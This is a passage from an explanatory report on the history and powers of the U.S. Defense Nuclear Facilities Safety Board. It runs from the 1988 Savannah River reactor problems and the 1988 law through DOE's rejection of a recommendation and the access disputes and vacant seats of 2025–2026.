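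The restart of Savannah River's P reactor in August 1988 showed how the difference affected reactor operations. P had been making tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of warheads. DOE shut it down in April for earthquake checks, which took four months instead of the expected two weeks. During that time, some of the tritium in the reactor decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. The engineer who calculated where to set the control rods didn't account for the helium-3 and made two other mistakes.

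On 7 August the operators found that the reactor needed its rods in a very different position from the one the engineer had predicted. The discrepancy was about one and a half times larger than any they had seen before. They discussed it with the engineer and kept going without explaining it, until the reactor could no longer hold its power and they shut it down early on 9 August. DOE approved another start the same day, based on Du Pont's explanation. The head of DOE's local safety branch later told GAO that his staff had neither the expertise nor the resources to check that explanation.

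Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River*, set what happened against commercial practice. The main differences in 1988, including the long-standing one in the buildings, were these:

| | Licensed commercial reactor | Savannah River reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Building around the reactor | Pressure-resistant containment | Building with filtered ventilation |
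| Start-up differs from prediction | Operators must act if the gap exceeds a set limit | No required comparison and no limit |
| Restart after an unplanned shutdown | On-site safety committee first reviews the cause | DOE accepted the contractor's explanation the same day |

The comparison of the buildings is a little unfair, because Savannah River's reactors ran at much lower temperatures and pressures than power reactors, so a broken pipe would have released less steam. The missing start-up check is harder to excuse, since it would have taken almost no resources. Peach added that the P reactor had never been out of control and that the event had endangered nobody. DOE grew more critical within days. On 17 August it sent Du Pont a strongly worded letter, and the company then shut the reactor down.

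### Chernobyl and the N Reactor

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet reactor used graphite blocks to slow its neutrons. The only large American reactor that at all resembled it was the N Reactor, which had opened at Hanford in 1963 with an intended life of 20 years. In the late 1950s the AEC's outside advisers had called a containment dome there "essential", but the agency built the reactor without one.

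DOE asked six experts under Louis Roddis to examine the N Reactor. They raised several basic safety concerns, and according to Peach, nearly all their recommendations had already appeared in DOE's internal studies. DOE shut down the reactor in January 1987 to improve its safety systems, and the reactor never produced plutonium again. DOE's own staff had evidently understood the problems, but there had been no one outside the department who could make their superiors deal with them.

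John Herrington, the Secretary of Energy, also asked the National Academies to study the department's larger reactors. He had begun to reform safety before Chernobyl, creating a senior safety post in 1985 after an internal report called the department's work on safety, health and the environment "a disgrace". A National Academies committee reported on the four production reactors in October 1987, in *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*. The report was reassuring on the main question, since the committee did not think the reactors were inherently unstable, as Chernobyl's had been. But the committee was unsure whether their filters would hold back radioactive material in a severe accident, and it suspected that the Savannah River reactors had cracks.

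The committee was harsher about management. It described "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors" and found that DOE relied almost entirely on those contractors to identify safety concerns, partly because they had more technical skill than its own staff. DOE often knew too little to recognise that it faced a choice between safety and production, which is a different fault from a manager overruling safety for the sake of production.

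Herrington followed the committee's advice and appointed a panel of outside experts, led by John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman. GAO did not consider the panel independent, because Herrington chose its members, DOE paid for its work, and it had to coordinate new inquiries with him. Herrington did not have to respond to its recommendations. When the P reactor's restart went wrong, Ahearne heard about it from a newspaper reporter, a week after DOE knew.

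### Glenn's bill and its rivals

The Democrats won control of the Senate in the 1986 elections, and Glenn, who had been asking GAO for reports on the weapons plants since 1980, became chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee. On 23 April 1987 he introduced S. 1085, a bill to create a safety board. Five days later, according to Exchange Monitor (1987), DOE surprised Congress by announcing a new definition of radioactive waste. With this change, DOE conceded that hazardous-waste law covered the chemicals mixed in with the waste, but it still judged nuclear safety for itself.

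By June DOE had accepted that it needed some kind of outside overseer. It wanted Congress to pay for rebuilding the plants, and it could hardly ask for the money while the public distrusted it. The disagreement was about the overseer's powers, and there were four main proposals:

- *Regulation by the NRC.* One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the existing regulator. Alvarez and Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, favoured this. The NRC did not want the job. It said that it lacked the resources and any experience of weapons production, and that it valued the separation between civilian and military uses of atomic energy.
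- *A new agency with binding powers.* Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, Hanford's home state, proposed a single administrator who could set limits on radioactive emissions and suspend work at a plant that did not reasonably protect the public.
- *A board that the secretary could not easily refuse.* Glenn's bill provided for three experts, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's approval. Their recommendations would be advisory, but rejecting an important one would be difficult.
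- *A purely advisory board.* DOE and the Defense Department wanted the secretary to keep the final decision, and Herrington wanted to appoint the members himself.

Glenn's board could not have shut anything down, as he insisted, but his bill would have put heavy pressure on the secretary to follow its important recommendations. Critics who called these binding in practice had a point. As Peach explained it, a secretary who refused one had to show that it was technically or economically infeasible, that there was no money for it, or that the president had exempted the plant for reasons of national security. If the secretary cited infeasibility, the president had to certify the refusal to Congress or overrule it. If the secretary cited lack of money, the plant had to close unless the president asked Congress for the funds.

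Supporters of a strong board argued that advice alone had already failed. Besides the missing dome at the N Reactor, they cited a 1966 report that called for major safety reforms but did not become public for 21 years. DOE's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, replied that earlier advisers had worked in private, and that a secretary who had to answer a board publicly would take it seriously. Glenn doubted this because much of what the board and the department would discuss was secret. His objection was strong, because publicity cannot put much pressure on a secretary over a danger the public is not allowed to know about.

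### "Unilaterally disarming"

The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had authority over the weapons program, held five days of hearings on the bill in October and November 1987. Its members worried most about tritium, which decays by about 5 percent a year and has to be replaced in each warhead. Only the reactors at Savannah River made it. Members feared that if safety demands kept those reactors shut, the arsenal would shrink without the Soviet Union giving up anything, and the United States would be "unilaterally disarming".

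This fear was reasonable in 1987 but turned out to be mistaken. The country made almost no new tritium between 1988 and 2003 and supplied its warheads with tritium from those it retired. This was possible only because the Cold War ended, which the senators could not have foreseen. But the case for haste was already weakening. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and Herrington admitted that the country was "awash in plutonium".

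The committee also had more ordinary objections. It thought that Glenn's wording could give a small leak the same standing as another Chernobyl, that the board might force DOE to spend money patching plants it would do better to replace, and that groups opposed to nuclear weapons might sue to make the board use its full powers. DOE's defenders also argued that critics were confusing a terrible environmental record with a fairly good safety record, as measured by injuries, lost working days and workers' radiation doses. The distinction was fair, but those figures measure harm that has already happened, so they would have looked just as good at Savannah River in 1985, when the emergency cooling was inadequate.

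### The compromise

The committee rewrote the bill in November 1987, borrowing the NRC's standard of "adequate protection" of the public. The standard became looser for weapons plants because the final law required the Board to consider the technical and economic feasibility of everything it recommended, whereas the NRC must ignore cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

The new version also reduced the president's role. An ordinary refusal by the secretary would go back to the Board and then to Congress. The president would be involved mainly when the Board saw an imminent or severe danger, or when the secretary called a recommendation impracticable because of the budget or the need for warheads. The committee left most environmental cleanup to EPA and the states, though the final law covered the high-level waste tanks at Hanford and Savannah River.

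Glenn still got much of what he wanted. The Board would have five members instead of three. The president would appoint them, and they could choose their own subjects of inquiry. The bill also required the Board to report after five years on whether it needed stronger powers, which reassured senators who thought it too weak. The bill then sat for months until Congress included it in the annual defence authorization act, which Reagan signed on 29 September 1988.

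The most damaging publicity began the next day, 30 September, when Glenn and Representative Mike Synar held a joint hearing and released a 1985 Du Pont memo describing 30 serious accidents at Savannah River's reactors. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page in October and published 85 articles about the weapons plants in the last three months of Reagan's presidency. The Arms Control Association, in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), partly credits "dramatic revelations" for the Board's creation. The earlier disclosures about Fernald and emergency cooling did contribute, but the memo came too late to affect the law.

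If the memo had come out a year earlier, Congress might have created a stronger body. In 1989 Representative David Skaggs of Colorado drafted an amendment to give the Board enforcement powers. Glenn, who called the law "a scaled-down version of my proposal", introduced a bill that July to change the Board's functions and apply workplace safety law to the plants. Congress left the Board without enforcement powers.

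## How does the Safety Board influence a department it cannot command?

The Board influences DOE mainly by making the Secretary of Energy answer expert safety advice in public and by a deadline. In the Board's first twenty years, secretaries accepted every formal recommendation. But DOE often took many years to do what it had agreed to, and in January 2020 it rejected a recommendation outright.

### The recommendation procedure

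A formal recommendation is usually a set of related requests under one title. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) gives the steps, which Congress last changed in January 2013:

1. Draft. The Board sends the secretary a draft, with its findings and supporting data, at least 30 days before the final version.
2. Comments. The secretary has 30 days to comment, and the Board can allow more time.
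3. Final recommendation. The Board sends this to the secretary and promptly publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public has 30 days to comment.
4. Response. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. The Board can allow up to 45 days more. The secretary publishes the response, and the public has another 30 days to comment on it.
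5. Implementation plan. For whatever the secretary accepts, DOE must send the Board a plan within 90 days of publishing the decision. It can take 45 days more if it tells the Board and Congress why.
6. Completion. DOE has one year from sending the plan to finish the work. If it needs longer, the secretary must give six committees of Congress the reasons and a new finishing date.

Without extensions, the procedure takes nearly eighteen months from draft to completion, so it suits long-standing weaknesses better than sudden ones. The draft stage, which Congress added in 2013, lets DOE correct mistakes but also argue over the wording before the public sees anything.

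If the secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and report them to the six committees. As Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade newsletter, pointed out in 2020, the committees cannot make DOE accept a recommendation it has rejected. Even after accepting one, the secretary can still cite the budget or the need for warheads as a reason not to carry it out, in a report to the president and Congress.

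When a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat, the Board sends it to both the president and the secretary without first sending a draft, and copies the Secretary of Defense. The secretary advises the president, who decides whether to accept the recommendation and must promptly give Congress the reasons. The law sets no deadline for the decision.

### Visits, letters and hearings

Formal recommendations are a small part of the Board's work. Its members and staff spend much more time visiting plants, reading documents and arguing with engineers. By the end of 1998, they and their consultants had made 1,398 site visits, according to Offenhauer. In fiscal 2025, DOE gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests (Department of Energy, 2026).

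In its first twenty years the Board never used its subpoena power or held a trial-like hearing. John Conway, its chairman until 2005, said early on that DOE was promptly supplying whatever the Board asked for. DOE no longer always does so. DNFSB (2026) lists eight access requests that DOE explicitly denied in the latest reporting period.

By the end of 2007, the Board had held 96 public hearings and meetings, many of them in towns near the plants, where members questioned DOE officials and contractors about what they had done since their last promise. Workers who didn't want to speak in public could meet members privately, and the Board's lawyers protected their identities.

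The Board stations resident inspectors at the main sites and publishes their weekly reports on its website. The inspectors wrote 249 in fiscal 2025, or about five a week, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. The reports let Congress, journalists and neighbours follow a problem long before the Board issues a formal recommendation about it.

The Board can also send a letter requiring DOE to report on a particular concern. It came to prefer these letters because they got answers faster. Before 1995 it issued 31 recommendations and 17 letters, while from 1995 to 2002 it issued 14 recommendations and 72 letters. DOE has to reply, but the reply can be a refusal. In December 2024 the Board asked when older plants would move to DOE's 2014 standard for analysing accidents. DOE answered the following June that it had no department-wide schedule and that the older methods were acceptable.

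DOE often fixes a problem after a conversation with the Board's staff, without either side writing a letter. This is quick and avoids embarrassing anyone, but the public may never hear about it. Counting the Board's recommendations therefore understates its influence.

### Restarting plutonium work at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. DOE stopped production there in 1989 because of safety and environmental problems but expected to resume soon. Members of the Board first visited in January 1990 to see whether the plant was ready.

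That April, DOE disclosed that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts. Enough plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, releasing a burst of radiation that may kill anyone nearby. A DOE official said that, on the most cautious assumptions, a chain reaction would take at least 400 grams. The ducts held about seventy times that amount, though not all in one place.

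The Board issued three recommendations in just over a month. It asked DOE to check the readiness of each building separately before restarting it, to compare the old buildings with modern safety standards over about four years, and to remove enough plutonium from the ducts to rule out a chain reaction. DOE accepted all three. To clean the ducts, it inspected them, analysed samples of the debris, had workers rehearse on a mock-up and wrote a separate procedure for each duct.

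The readiness checks went less well. DOE began with Building 559, a laboratory that analysed plutonium, and reviewed it before fixing problems it already knew about. On 30 September 1991 the Board issued another recommendation, asking DOE to resolve, or nearly resolve, the safety problems before finishing the review. On 5 December Congress barred DOE from restarting any plutonium production building at Rocky Flats until the Board found that the public was adequately protected. DOE completed a second review in January 1992. The Board considered it adequate, and DOE authorised the laboratory to resume work. The Cold War had ended by then, and the plant did not make any more pits.

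Rocky Flats is weaker evidence for the power of advice than it first appears, because DOE satisfied the Board only after Congress had given the Board a veto there. But the Board used what it learned there to make a wider recommendation in 1992, and DOE later revised its rules on readiness reviews at all its nuclear sites. In December 2023 the Board questioned a plan to loosen those rules by letting a plant restart without such a review after a shutdown of up to 18 months. DOE says it worked with the Board on these concerns before issuing the final version in September 2024.

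### Leftover plutonium and corroding fuel

When weapons production stopped at the end of the 1980s, managers thought the halt would be short. They left plutonium in pipes, tanks and temporary packaging, and they left spent reactor fuel in pools of water. Most of this material was still there five years later.

Davis Hurt, an engineer on the Board's staff, estimated the amount of loose plutonium at about 20,000 kilograms, with the worst problems at Rocky Flats. Plastic packaging was breaking down and giving off hydrogen. One drum of plutonium waste had exploded and contaminated two workers. At Hanford, corroding fuel lay in two leak-prone pools a few hundred yards from the Columbia River. In 1990, DOE had closed the plant that could have processed the fuel.

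The Board issued Recommendation 94-1 on 26 May 1994. It asked DOE to make the most dangerous materials safe within two to three years, and to bring all plutonium metal and oxide up to its own storage standard within about eight. The secretary, Hazel O'Leary, accepted it that August, and DOE produced an acceptable plan in February 1995. In the plan, DOE promised to remove the fuel from the Hanford pools between 1997 and 1999.

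By January 2000 DOE had dealt with the most urgent hazards, including plutonium stored in contact with plastic. But it had fallen behind on much of the rest, and the Board issued a follow-up, Recommendation 2000-1. Workers finished removing the Hanford fuel in 2004, five years late, and the radioactive sludge beneath it in 2019.

DNFSB's *All Recommendations* shows that the follow-up was still open in January 2009. When the Board closed it, in a letter dated 19 December, DOE had met 47 of the 50 commitments in its plan, according to Fletcher, a trade journalist. The letter must date from 2009 or later, so the whole effort took more than fifteen years. Even so, 94-1 is probably the Board's clearest success. DOE did not at first agree that the problems were urgent, and it started the Hanford fuel project because of pressure from the Board. It also dealt with the most dangerous materials first.

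### Integrated safety management

Recommendation 95-2, issued on 11 October 1995, covered how DOE planned all hazardous work. DOE had separate programs for protecting the public, workers and the environment, each with its own rules and staff. The Board wanted one system that people would use while planning a job. DOE called this "integrated safety management". In this system, a team defines the work, analyses the hazards, chooses controls, does the work within those controls, and uses the results to improve the next job.

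DOE's 1996 plan began with ten facilities. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, extended the system to all highly hazardous work, and in 1999 the next secretary, Bill Richardson, told every site to have it in place by September 2000. DOE also signed agreements with its contractors that worked somewhat like NRC licences. They made specific safety controls part of the contract, which made it harder for contractors to treat the controls as goals. More than 100 of these agreements were in force by late 1999.

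It is harder to tell how much safer the work became. In September 2004 the Board complained of a string of accidents and near misses at Hanford's waste tanks, including one in which a worker received an excessive radiation dose, and said a site with a mature system should not have so many. A. J. Eggenberger, then the Board's chairman, told Congress in 2009 that safety shortcomings could "almost always" be traced to a failure to apply integrated safety management. That may be true, but the system is so broad that almost any accident would count as a failure to apply it.

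### Why acceptance is a weak measure

The Department of Energy's *Board Recommendations* lists 63 formal recommendations since 1990. Half of them date from the first five years:

| Years | Recommendations issued |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 |
| 1995–1999 | 8 |
| 2000–2004 | 8 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 |
| 2020–2026 | 2 |

The Board counted 227 separate requests in its first fifty recommendations, according to DNFSB's *Recommendations*. It has issued 63 recommendations in total, the most recent in 2023, and DOE lists all but three as closed. By January 2026 the Board had one member, short of the quorum of three set by DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016).

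Secretaries accepted every recommendation in the first twenty years, but that is weak evidence about safety because accepting a recommendation is much easier than rejecting it. A secretary who rejects one must publish the reasons and explain them to Congress, whereas acceptance only commits DOE to writing a plan, which it can then revise or delay. In its fifth annual report, in 1995, the Board said that it had no trouble getting secretaries to accept its advice and that the problem was "subsequent inaction and failure to implement recommendations".

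Writing the plans could take years. In March 1990 the Board asked DOE to identify which safety standards applied at its main sites and to assess whether they were good enough. DOE needed five drafts and 51 months to produce a plan that the Board would approve. The Board then moved the subject into a newer recommendation, 95-2, and the original counts as closed because it was replaced.

The Board's September 2014 recommendation on emergency planning shows the same pattern. It followed a truck fire and a release of radioactive material at an underground waste site in New Mexico. DOE accepted the recommendation that November but said it would need more than the year the law allows to carry it out (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*). Weapons Complex Monitor reported the following spring that DOE's plan had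 tasks running into late 2017. In February 2017 the Board's chairman called the plan "inadequate and significantly behind schedule", according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

Other closing dates also suggest that the one-year limit has little effect in practice. A recommendation from 2000 on keeping safety equipment in working order closed in August 2007, and one from 2019 on safety analysis at the Pantex warhead plant in Texas closed in January 2025. Some of this work was too difficult for anyone to finish in a year, but the only penalty for missing the deadline is another report to Congress.

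A better test of the Board's influence is whether DOE did something it would not otherwise have done, and did it in time to matter. By that test, the Board did well on leftover plutonium, but its success on integrated safety management is less clear.

### The campaign for a regulator

DOE's slow progress revived an argument Congress had settled in 1988 about whether the weapons plants needed a regulator. In February 1994 Representative George Miller of California introduced a bill to make the NRC license all new DOE nuclear facilities, but it never reached a vote. The following January O'Leary asked a committee co-led by John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, to study outside regulation.

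The Ahearne committee reported in December 1995 that outside agencies should regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. It blamed many of the safety problems on "the inherent conflict of interest between mission and self-regulation", made worse by decades of secrecy. It thought DOE could not win back public trust while it judged its own safety. The committee wanted an existing agency to do the job, either the NRC, with the Board's experts added, or a larger Board with the power to enforce its decisions.

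A year later DOE chose the NRC to take over during the next ten years, and in 1997 the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, supported the plan. Peña, who had replaced O'Leary, wanted to test it first. In a two-year pilot, NRC staff would practise regulating the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, then selected facilities at Oak Ridge and Savannah River. In May 1998 GAO criticised the choice of sites because none included a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination. The pilots could test whether the NRC was able to regulate a research laboratory, but not whether it could regulate the kinds of sites that worried people.

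The plan stalled soon afterwards. Peña left in June 1998, Jackson's successor at the NRC was less keen, and Richardson supported integrated safety management instead. Offenhauer writes that the plan was already losing momentum when GAO's criticism appeared. The plan also needed a new law, and the Senate Armed Services Committee opposed it. The committee feared that lawyers, judges and outside objectors would slow weapons work, much as its members had in 1987. In March 2000 Representative Thomas Bliley of Virginia proposed abolishing the Board and moving its staff to the NRC, but this failed too.

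The Board defended the existing arrangement throughout. It made four main arguments:

- *Cost.* Conway cited estimates that the NRC would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year. The Board cost about $17 million.
- *Delay.* Regulation would bring lawsuits and formal hearings, when DOE's problems needed engineering.
- *Existing rules.* EPA and the states already regulated much of DOE's hazardous waste, and DOE itself could shut down a contractor's work. Joseph DiNunno, a Board member who sat on Ahearne's committee and dissented from its report, said that DOE now regulated itself only in a limited area.
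- *Expertise.* DOE's basic weakness was a shortage of technically skilled staff, which a new regulator would not cure.

The argument about expertise is probably the strongest. An inspector's order would not have given DOE the technical knowledge that the National Academies found it lacked in 1987. The cost comparison is less fair, because a regulator that licenses and inspects every plant does far more than a board of advisers. And the limited area in which DOE still regulated itself was nuclear safety at the weapons plants, which was the subject of the dispute.

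Eggenberger told the Senate in 1992 that recommendations were in many ways stronger than regulation, because the Board worked directly with a secretary who was "serious about safety". He was describing James Watkins, a retired admiral from the nuclear submarine program. Recommendations work well under a secretary like Watkins because their effect depends on the secretary's attitude, but a regulator's order would also bind a secretary who cared less about safety.

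### The 2018 assessment

By the late 2010s critics were more worried about the Board itself than about its legal powers. The Board hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises government agencies, to examine how it worked. The Academy's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) concluded that the Board had recently underperformed, but that its job was as important as ever because DOE was increasing weapons production in ageing buildings.

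The panel found that, over several years, the Board had sent DOE significantly fewer letters, reports and recommendations. DOE officials, Board members and others told the panel that the quality of the Board's dealings with DOE was at an "all-time low". The panel attributed much of this to distrust among the four members then in office, who disagreed about the Board's purpose and the extent of its authority and drew the staff into their disputes. Three earlier outside reviews had found similar problems under different members, which suggests that personalities were not the whole explanation. The panel also criticised a May 2018 DOE order that restricted the Board's access to information.

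The Board's recommendations, letters and reports all declined, and it issued no recommendations from 2016 to 2018. Recommendations had been falling since 1995, partly because members preferred letters and some of the worst sites, such as Rocky Flats, had since closed. But this doesn't explain the decline in letters and reports.

The panel recommended bringing in new members, agreeing on what the Board was for, rebuilding relations with DOE's leaders and appointing an executive director to run the staff. Congress created that post in December 2019. By then the Board's members were openly divided over a recommendation that DOE had rejected.

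### The tritium rejection

The Savannah River Site still handles tritium for American warheads. On 11 June 2019 the Board issued Recommendation 2019-2, warning that an accident at the tritium buildings could cause "acute radiation sickness or fatality in a significant number of individuals" (Federal Register, 2020). The Board asked for stronger safety controls and better safety programs there.

The Department of Energy (DOE) rejected the Board's recommendation on the Savannah River Site tritium facilities on 10 September 2019. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the local watchdog group SRS Watch, called this the first rejection in the Board's history. The recommendation went to the Secretary of Energy, Rick Perry, but DOE's *Recommendation 2019-2, Safety of the Savannah River Site Tritium Facilities* shows that Lisa Gordon-Hagerty answered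 it. She headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, so the official responsible for producing the weapons also decided whether the safety advice was necessary.

The Board reaffirmed the recommendation on 5 December, but its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted against it. Hamilton (2019) commented in *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter* that a DOE briefing in October had not changed his view that the recommendation was unnecessary. DOE gave its final refusal on 3 January 2020. Gordon-Hagerty wrote that the public and workers already had adequate protection, and that further action would be "unnecessarily duplicative" of work already under way (Department of Energy).

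A formal recommendation would have added little except paperwork if DOE was already fixing the problem, but the Board's staff examined the work that June and criticized what DOE had done so far, according to SRS Watch (2020). The Board also suspected that DOE had another motive. Most of the people at risk worked for DOE or its contractors, and the Board feared that DOE did not count them as part of the public the Board exists to protect. DOE avoided the question in its report to Congress (Leone, 2020, *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*).

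After the rejection, DOE still had to defend its actions in public, and the Board's staff kept checking them. But a public refusal embarrasses an energy secretary much less when the Board's chairman agrees with it. DOE still lists the recommendation as open.

DOE gave a mixed response to the Board's next recommendation, made in 2020, on DOE's nuclear safety rules. It reported its final decision to Congress under the clause that covers full or partial rejection (Department of Energy, 2021), but it also wrote a plan with 17 milestones, so it evidently accepted part of the recommendation. It had completed 11 milestones by the end of September 2024, and over the next eight months it told the Board that three more would be late.

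## What happens when the Energy Department withholds access and Board seats stay empty?

The Board still inspects plants and writes letters, but it can no longer issue formal recommendations, and DOE can more easily ignore the rest of the Board's work. This happened without Congress repealing any of the Board's powers. DOE restricted the Board's access in 2018, Congress overruled DOE in 2019, and DOE restored several of those restrictions in 2026, when only one of the Board's five seats was filled. The Board has clearly lost information, but it is much harder to tell whether the weapons plants have also become more dangerous.

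### The chairman who wanted to close the Board

In summer 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed that the government abolish it. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, he called the Board a relic of the Cold War and thought it duplicated work already done by DOE and its weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The other members objected and the idea went no further. Sullivan had also given the White House budget office a milder option, with fewer engineers in Washington and more inspectors at the plants. In August 2018 his successor, Bruce Hamilton, proposed a very similar plan, which would have cut the staff from 117 to 79, according to Scientific American's *White House Hobbles Nuclear Weapons Safety Agency*.

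Sullivan had a point about duplication, because DOE has its own safety staff. But they work for the secretary who sets the production targets, and DOE has been lenient with its contractors. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, found that between 2006 and 2016 the department waived or sharply reduced 19 of 21 major fines for safety breaches and other workplace violations. Contractors avoided paying $3.3 million of a possible $7.3 million.

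The Board's practice of publishing its inspectors' weekly site reports also caused friction. In autumn 2017 Frank Klotz, the head of NNSA, urged the Board to stop. He said that unflattering news stories might discourage workers from raising problems, though the reports don't name workers. Hamilton suggested that inspectors report to the members orally instead, but the Board kept publishing the reports.

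### Order 140.1

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the Board. The order narrowed the Board's view in four ways, three of which Crosscut's *Trump limits access of board overseeing safety at Hanford site* (2019) also describes:

- *Places.* DOE would decide where the Board could look, and it closed its less hazardous nuclear buildings to routine inspection. The Board's staff calculated that these made up 71 percent of the buildings they could then inspect. They included the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the New Mexico waste site where the 2014 leak exposed 21 workers.
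- *Subjects.* The Board could make recommendations only about dangers to people outside the plants, which left out roughly 39,000 workers.
- *Documents and meetings.* Drafts, internal meetings and anything else DOE considered "predecisional" were off limits.
- *People.* DOE employees and contractors needed the department's permission to talk to the Board's staff.

DOE said the order would improve efficiency and cut costs without hindering the Board. Its press office added that the order kept DOE from handing its own safety responsibilities to the Board. Matthew Moury, the official in charge of worker and public safety, told a hearing that August, "The buck stops with us." He was right as a matter of law, since the secretary answers for safety at the plants, but restricting what the Board can see as an adviser doesn't make the secretary any more responsible.

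DOE wrote the order limiting the Board with help from the contractors the Board inspects, but did not consult the Board, the unions or the towns near the plants. Craig Leasure, a senior manager at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, told state lawmakers that he had been "one of the people on the team".

Even Hamilton, who had voted against hearings on the order, called it "a subtle attempt to say that the board doesn't get to decide" when to step in. The Board's technical director, Chris Roscetti, testified that four recent requests had gone unanswered, including one for information to check a worker's safety complaint at Los Alamos and one about adding a shift there to make more plutonium parts. DOE's witnesses disagreed about what the order meant. NNSA's chief of staff said inspectors who wanted to enter the less hazardous buildings would get in, while Moury said such a request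 would need "discussion" first.

An order cannot override a statute, and the statute still entitled the Board to ready access to whatever it considered necessary. David Jonas, a former general counsel to both NNSA and the Board, told ProPublica that the order nonetheless gave DOE "more power to resist" requests. A plant manager is likely to follow the department's instructions, and the Board then has to contest each refusal separately, which takes time even when it wins.

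### How Congress answered

Congress responded in December 2019 through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which requires DOE to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access". The secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. Congress also barred the Board from publishing "deliberative process information", or material from decisions still under discussion. This ban makes sense only if the Board is entitled to see that material. DNFSB (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Energy with its legal arguments attached, adds that GAO later found DOE had wrongly tried, in its 2018 order, to give itself the power to decide what the Board could access.

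DOE replaced the order with a new version, 140.1A, and in February 2022 signed an agreement with the Board on how the two would work together. DOE refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*. As late as July 2025, the Board wrote to Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months, in a letter posted on DOE's website.

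### The empty seats

The Board's membership was shrinking by then. It had four members in 2018 and fell below its quorum of three for the first time under President Biden. The Senate's confirmation of Patricia Lee in July 2024 brought it back to three. Joyce Connery, who had chaired the Board since 2021, retired at the start of 2025, leaving only Lee and Thomas Summers, too few for a quorum. Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025, and Lee has been the only member since.

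Summers might have stayed if his departure would have cost the Board its quorum. Under a rule from the 2019 act, reprinted in DNFSB (2023), that is the only case in which members may serve past the end of their terms. But the Board had already lost its quorum, as ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* pointed out. The rule helps a board that is about to fall below three members keep its quorum, but it speeds the decline of a board already below three.

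Congress had planned for a short gap. When the Board lacks a quorum, the U.S. Code lets the chairperson, in consultation with another eligible member, use most of the Board's powers for up to a year, including the power to make recommendations. That year ended in January 2026, and the arrangement was arguably unusable after October 2025, when Lee had nobody left to consult.

One member can still hold hearings, ask DOE for reports and tell Congress what DOE has refused. The Board's staff of more than a hundred also continue to inspect the plants, using powers the members delegated to them. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, noted that the Board was still examining the plutonium building at Los Alamos. But DOE no longer faces formal recommendations that the secretary must answer in public. Some DOE officials have blamed the missing quorum for the department's failure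 to answer the Board's requests. Lee replied that the law doesn't make DOE's duty to cooperate depend on a quorum. She seems to be right, since the law lets fewer than three members hold hearings and was plainly meant to keep the Board working.

Neither administration has fully explained the vacancies in public. The White House said in autumn 2025 that it was interviewing candidates, according to Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*. It had announced no nominations by the following July. Yet it asked Congress for $45 million for the Board in fiscal 2027, $3 million more than the year before, which suggests that it doesn't intend to close the Board. Neglect is at least as likely an explanation as a plan, and two presidents from different parties have let seats stay empty. GAO thinks the Board could take several years to return to full strength even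 if the Senate confirmed new members at once.

### What DOE refused in 2026

For five months in 2025, the Board's staff tried without success to discuss fire protection at PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where NNSA tests how plutonium behaves without setting off a nuclear explosion. NNSA was considering exempting the laboratory from Department of Energy rules on fire suppression and on protecting people underground, although its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption before the Board could review it. The Board told Congress about this in a January 2026 letter, which is on the department's website, but said that the secretary had not formally refused anything.

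On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, one from NNSA and one from DOE's cleanup office, sent a memo to the managers of DOE's sites. They wrote that some managers had complained that the Board's staff sought more access than the law allowed. The Board, they said, was an advisory body and could review only safety standards already in force. They told managers not to give it draft rules or "executive deliberative information", and to watch for requests about nuclear weapons themselves or about buildings that were not "defense nuclear facilities", the only kind the Board oversees. A manager who doubted whether a request was proper was to withhold the information and ask headquarters. The memo was to take precedence over any conflicting DOE order.

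Refusals followed, and a few had already begun. DNFSB, writing to Congress on 10 July, called its access problems "the most significant in its history". It listed eight explicit refusals between January and June, along with other requests that DOE had left unanswered for so long that the Board counted them as refused. The main ones were:

| Site | What DOE withheld | Reason DOE gave |
|---|---|---|
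| All NNSA sites | A regular safety call between headquarters and the sites | Only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Nevada | Parts of managers' biweekly reports and of safety schedules | Not about defense nuclear facilities |
| Nevada | Site databases | Request "under review" |
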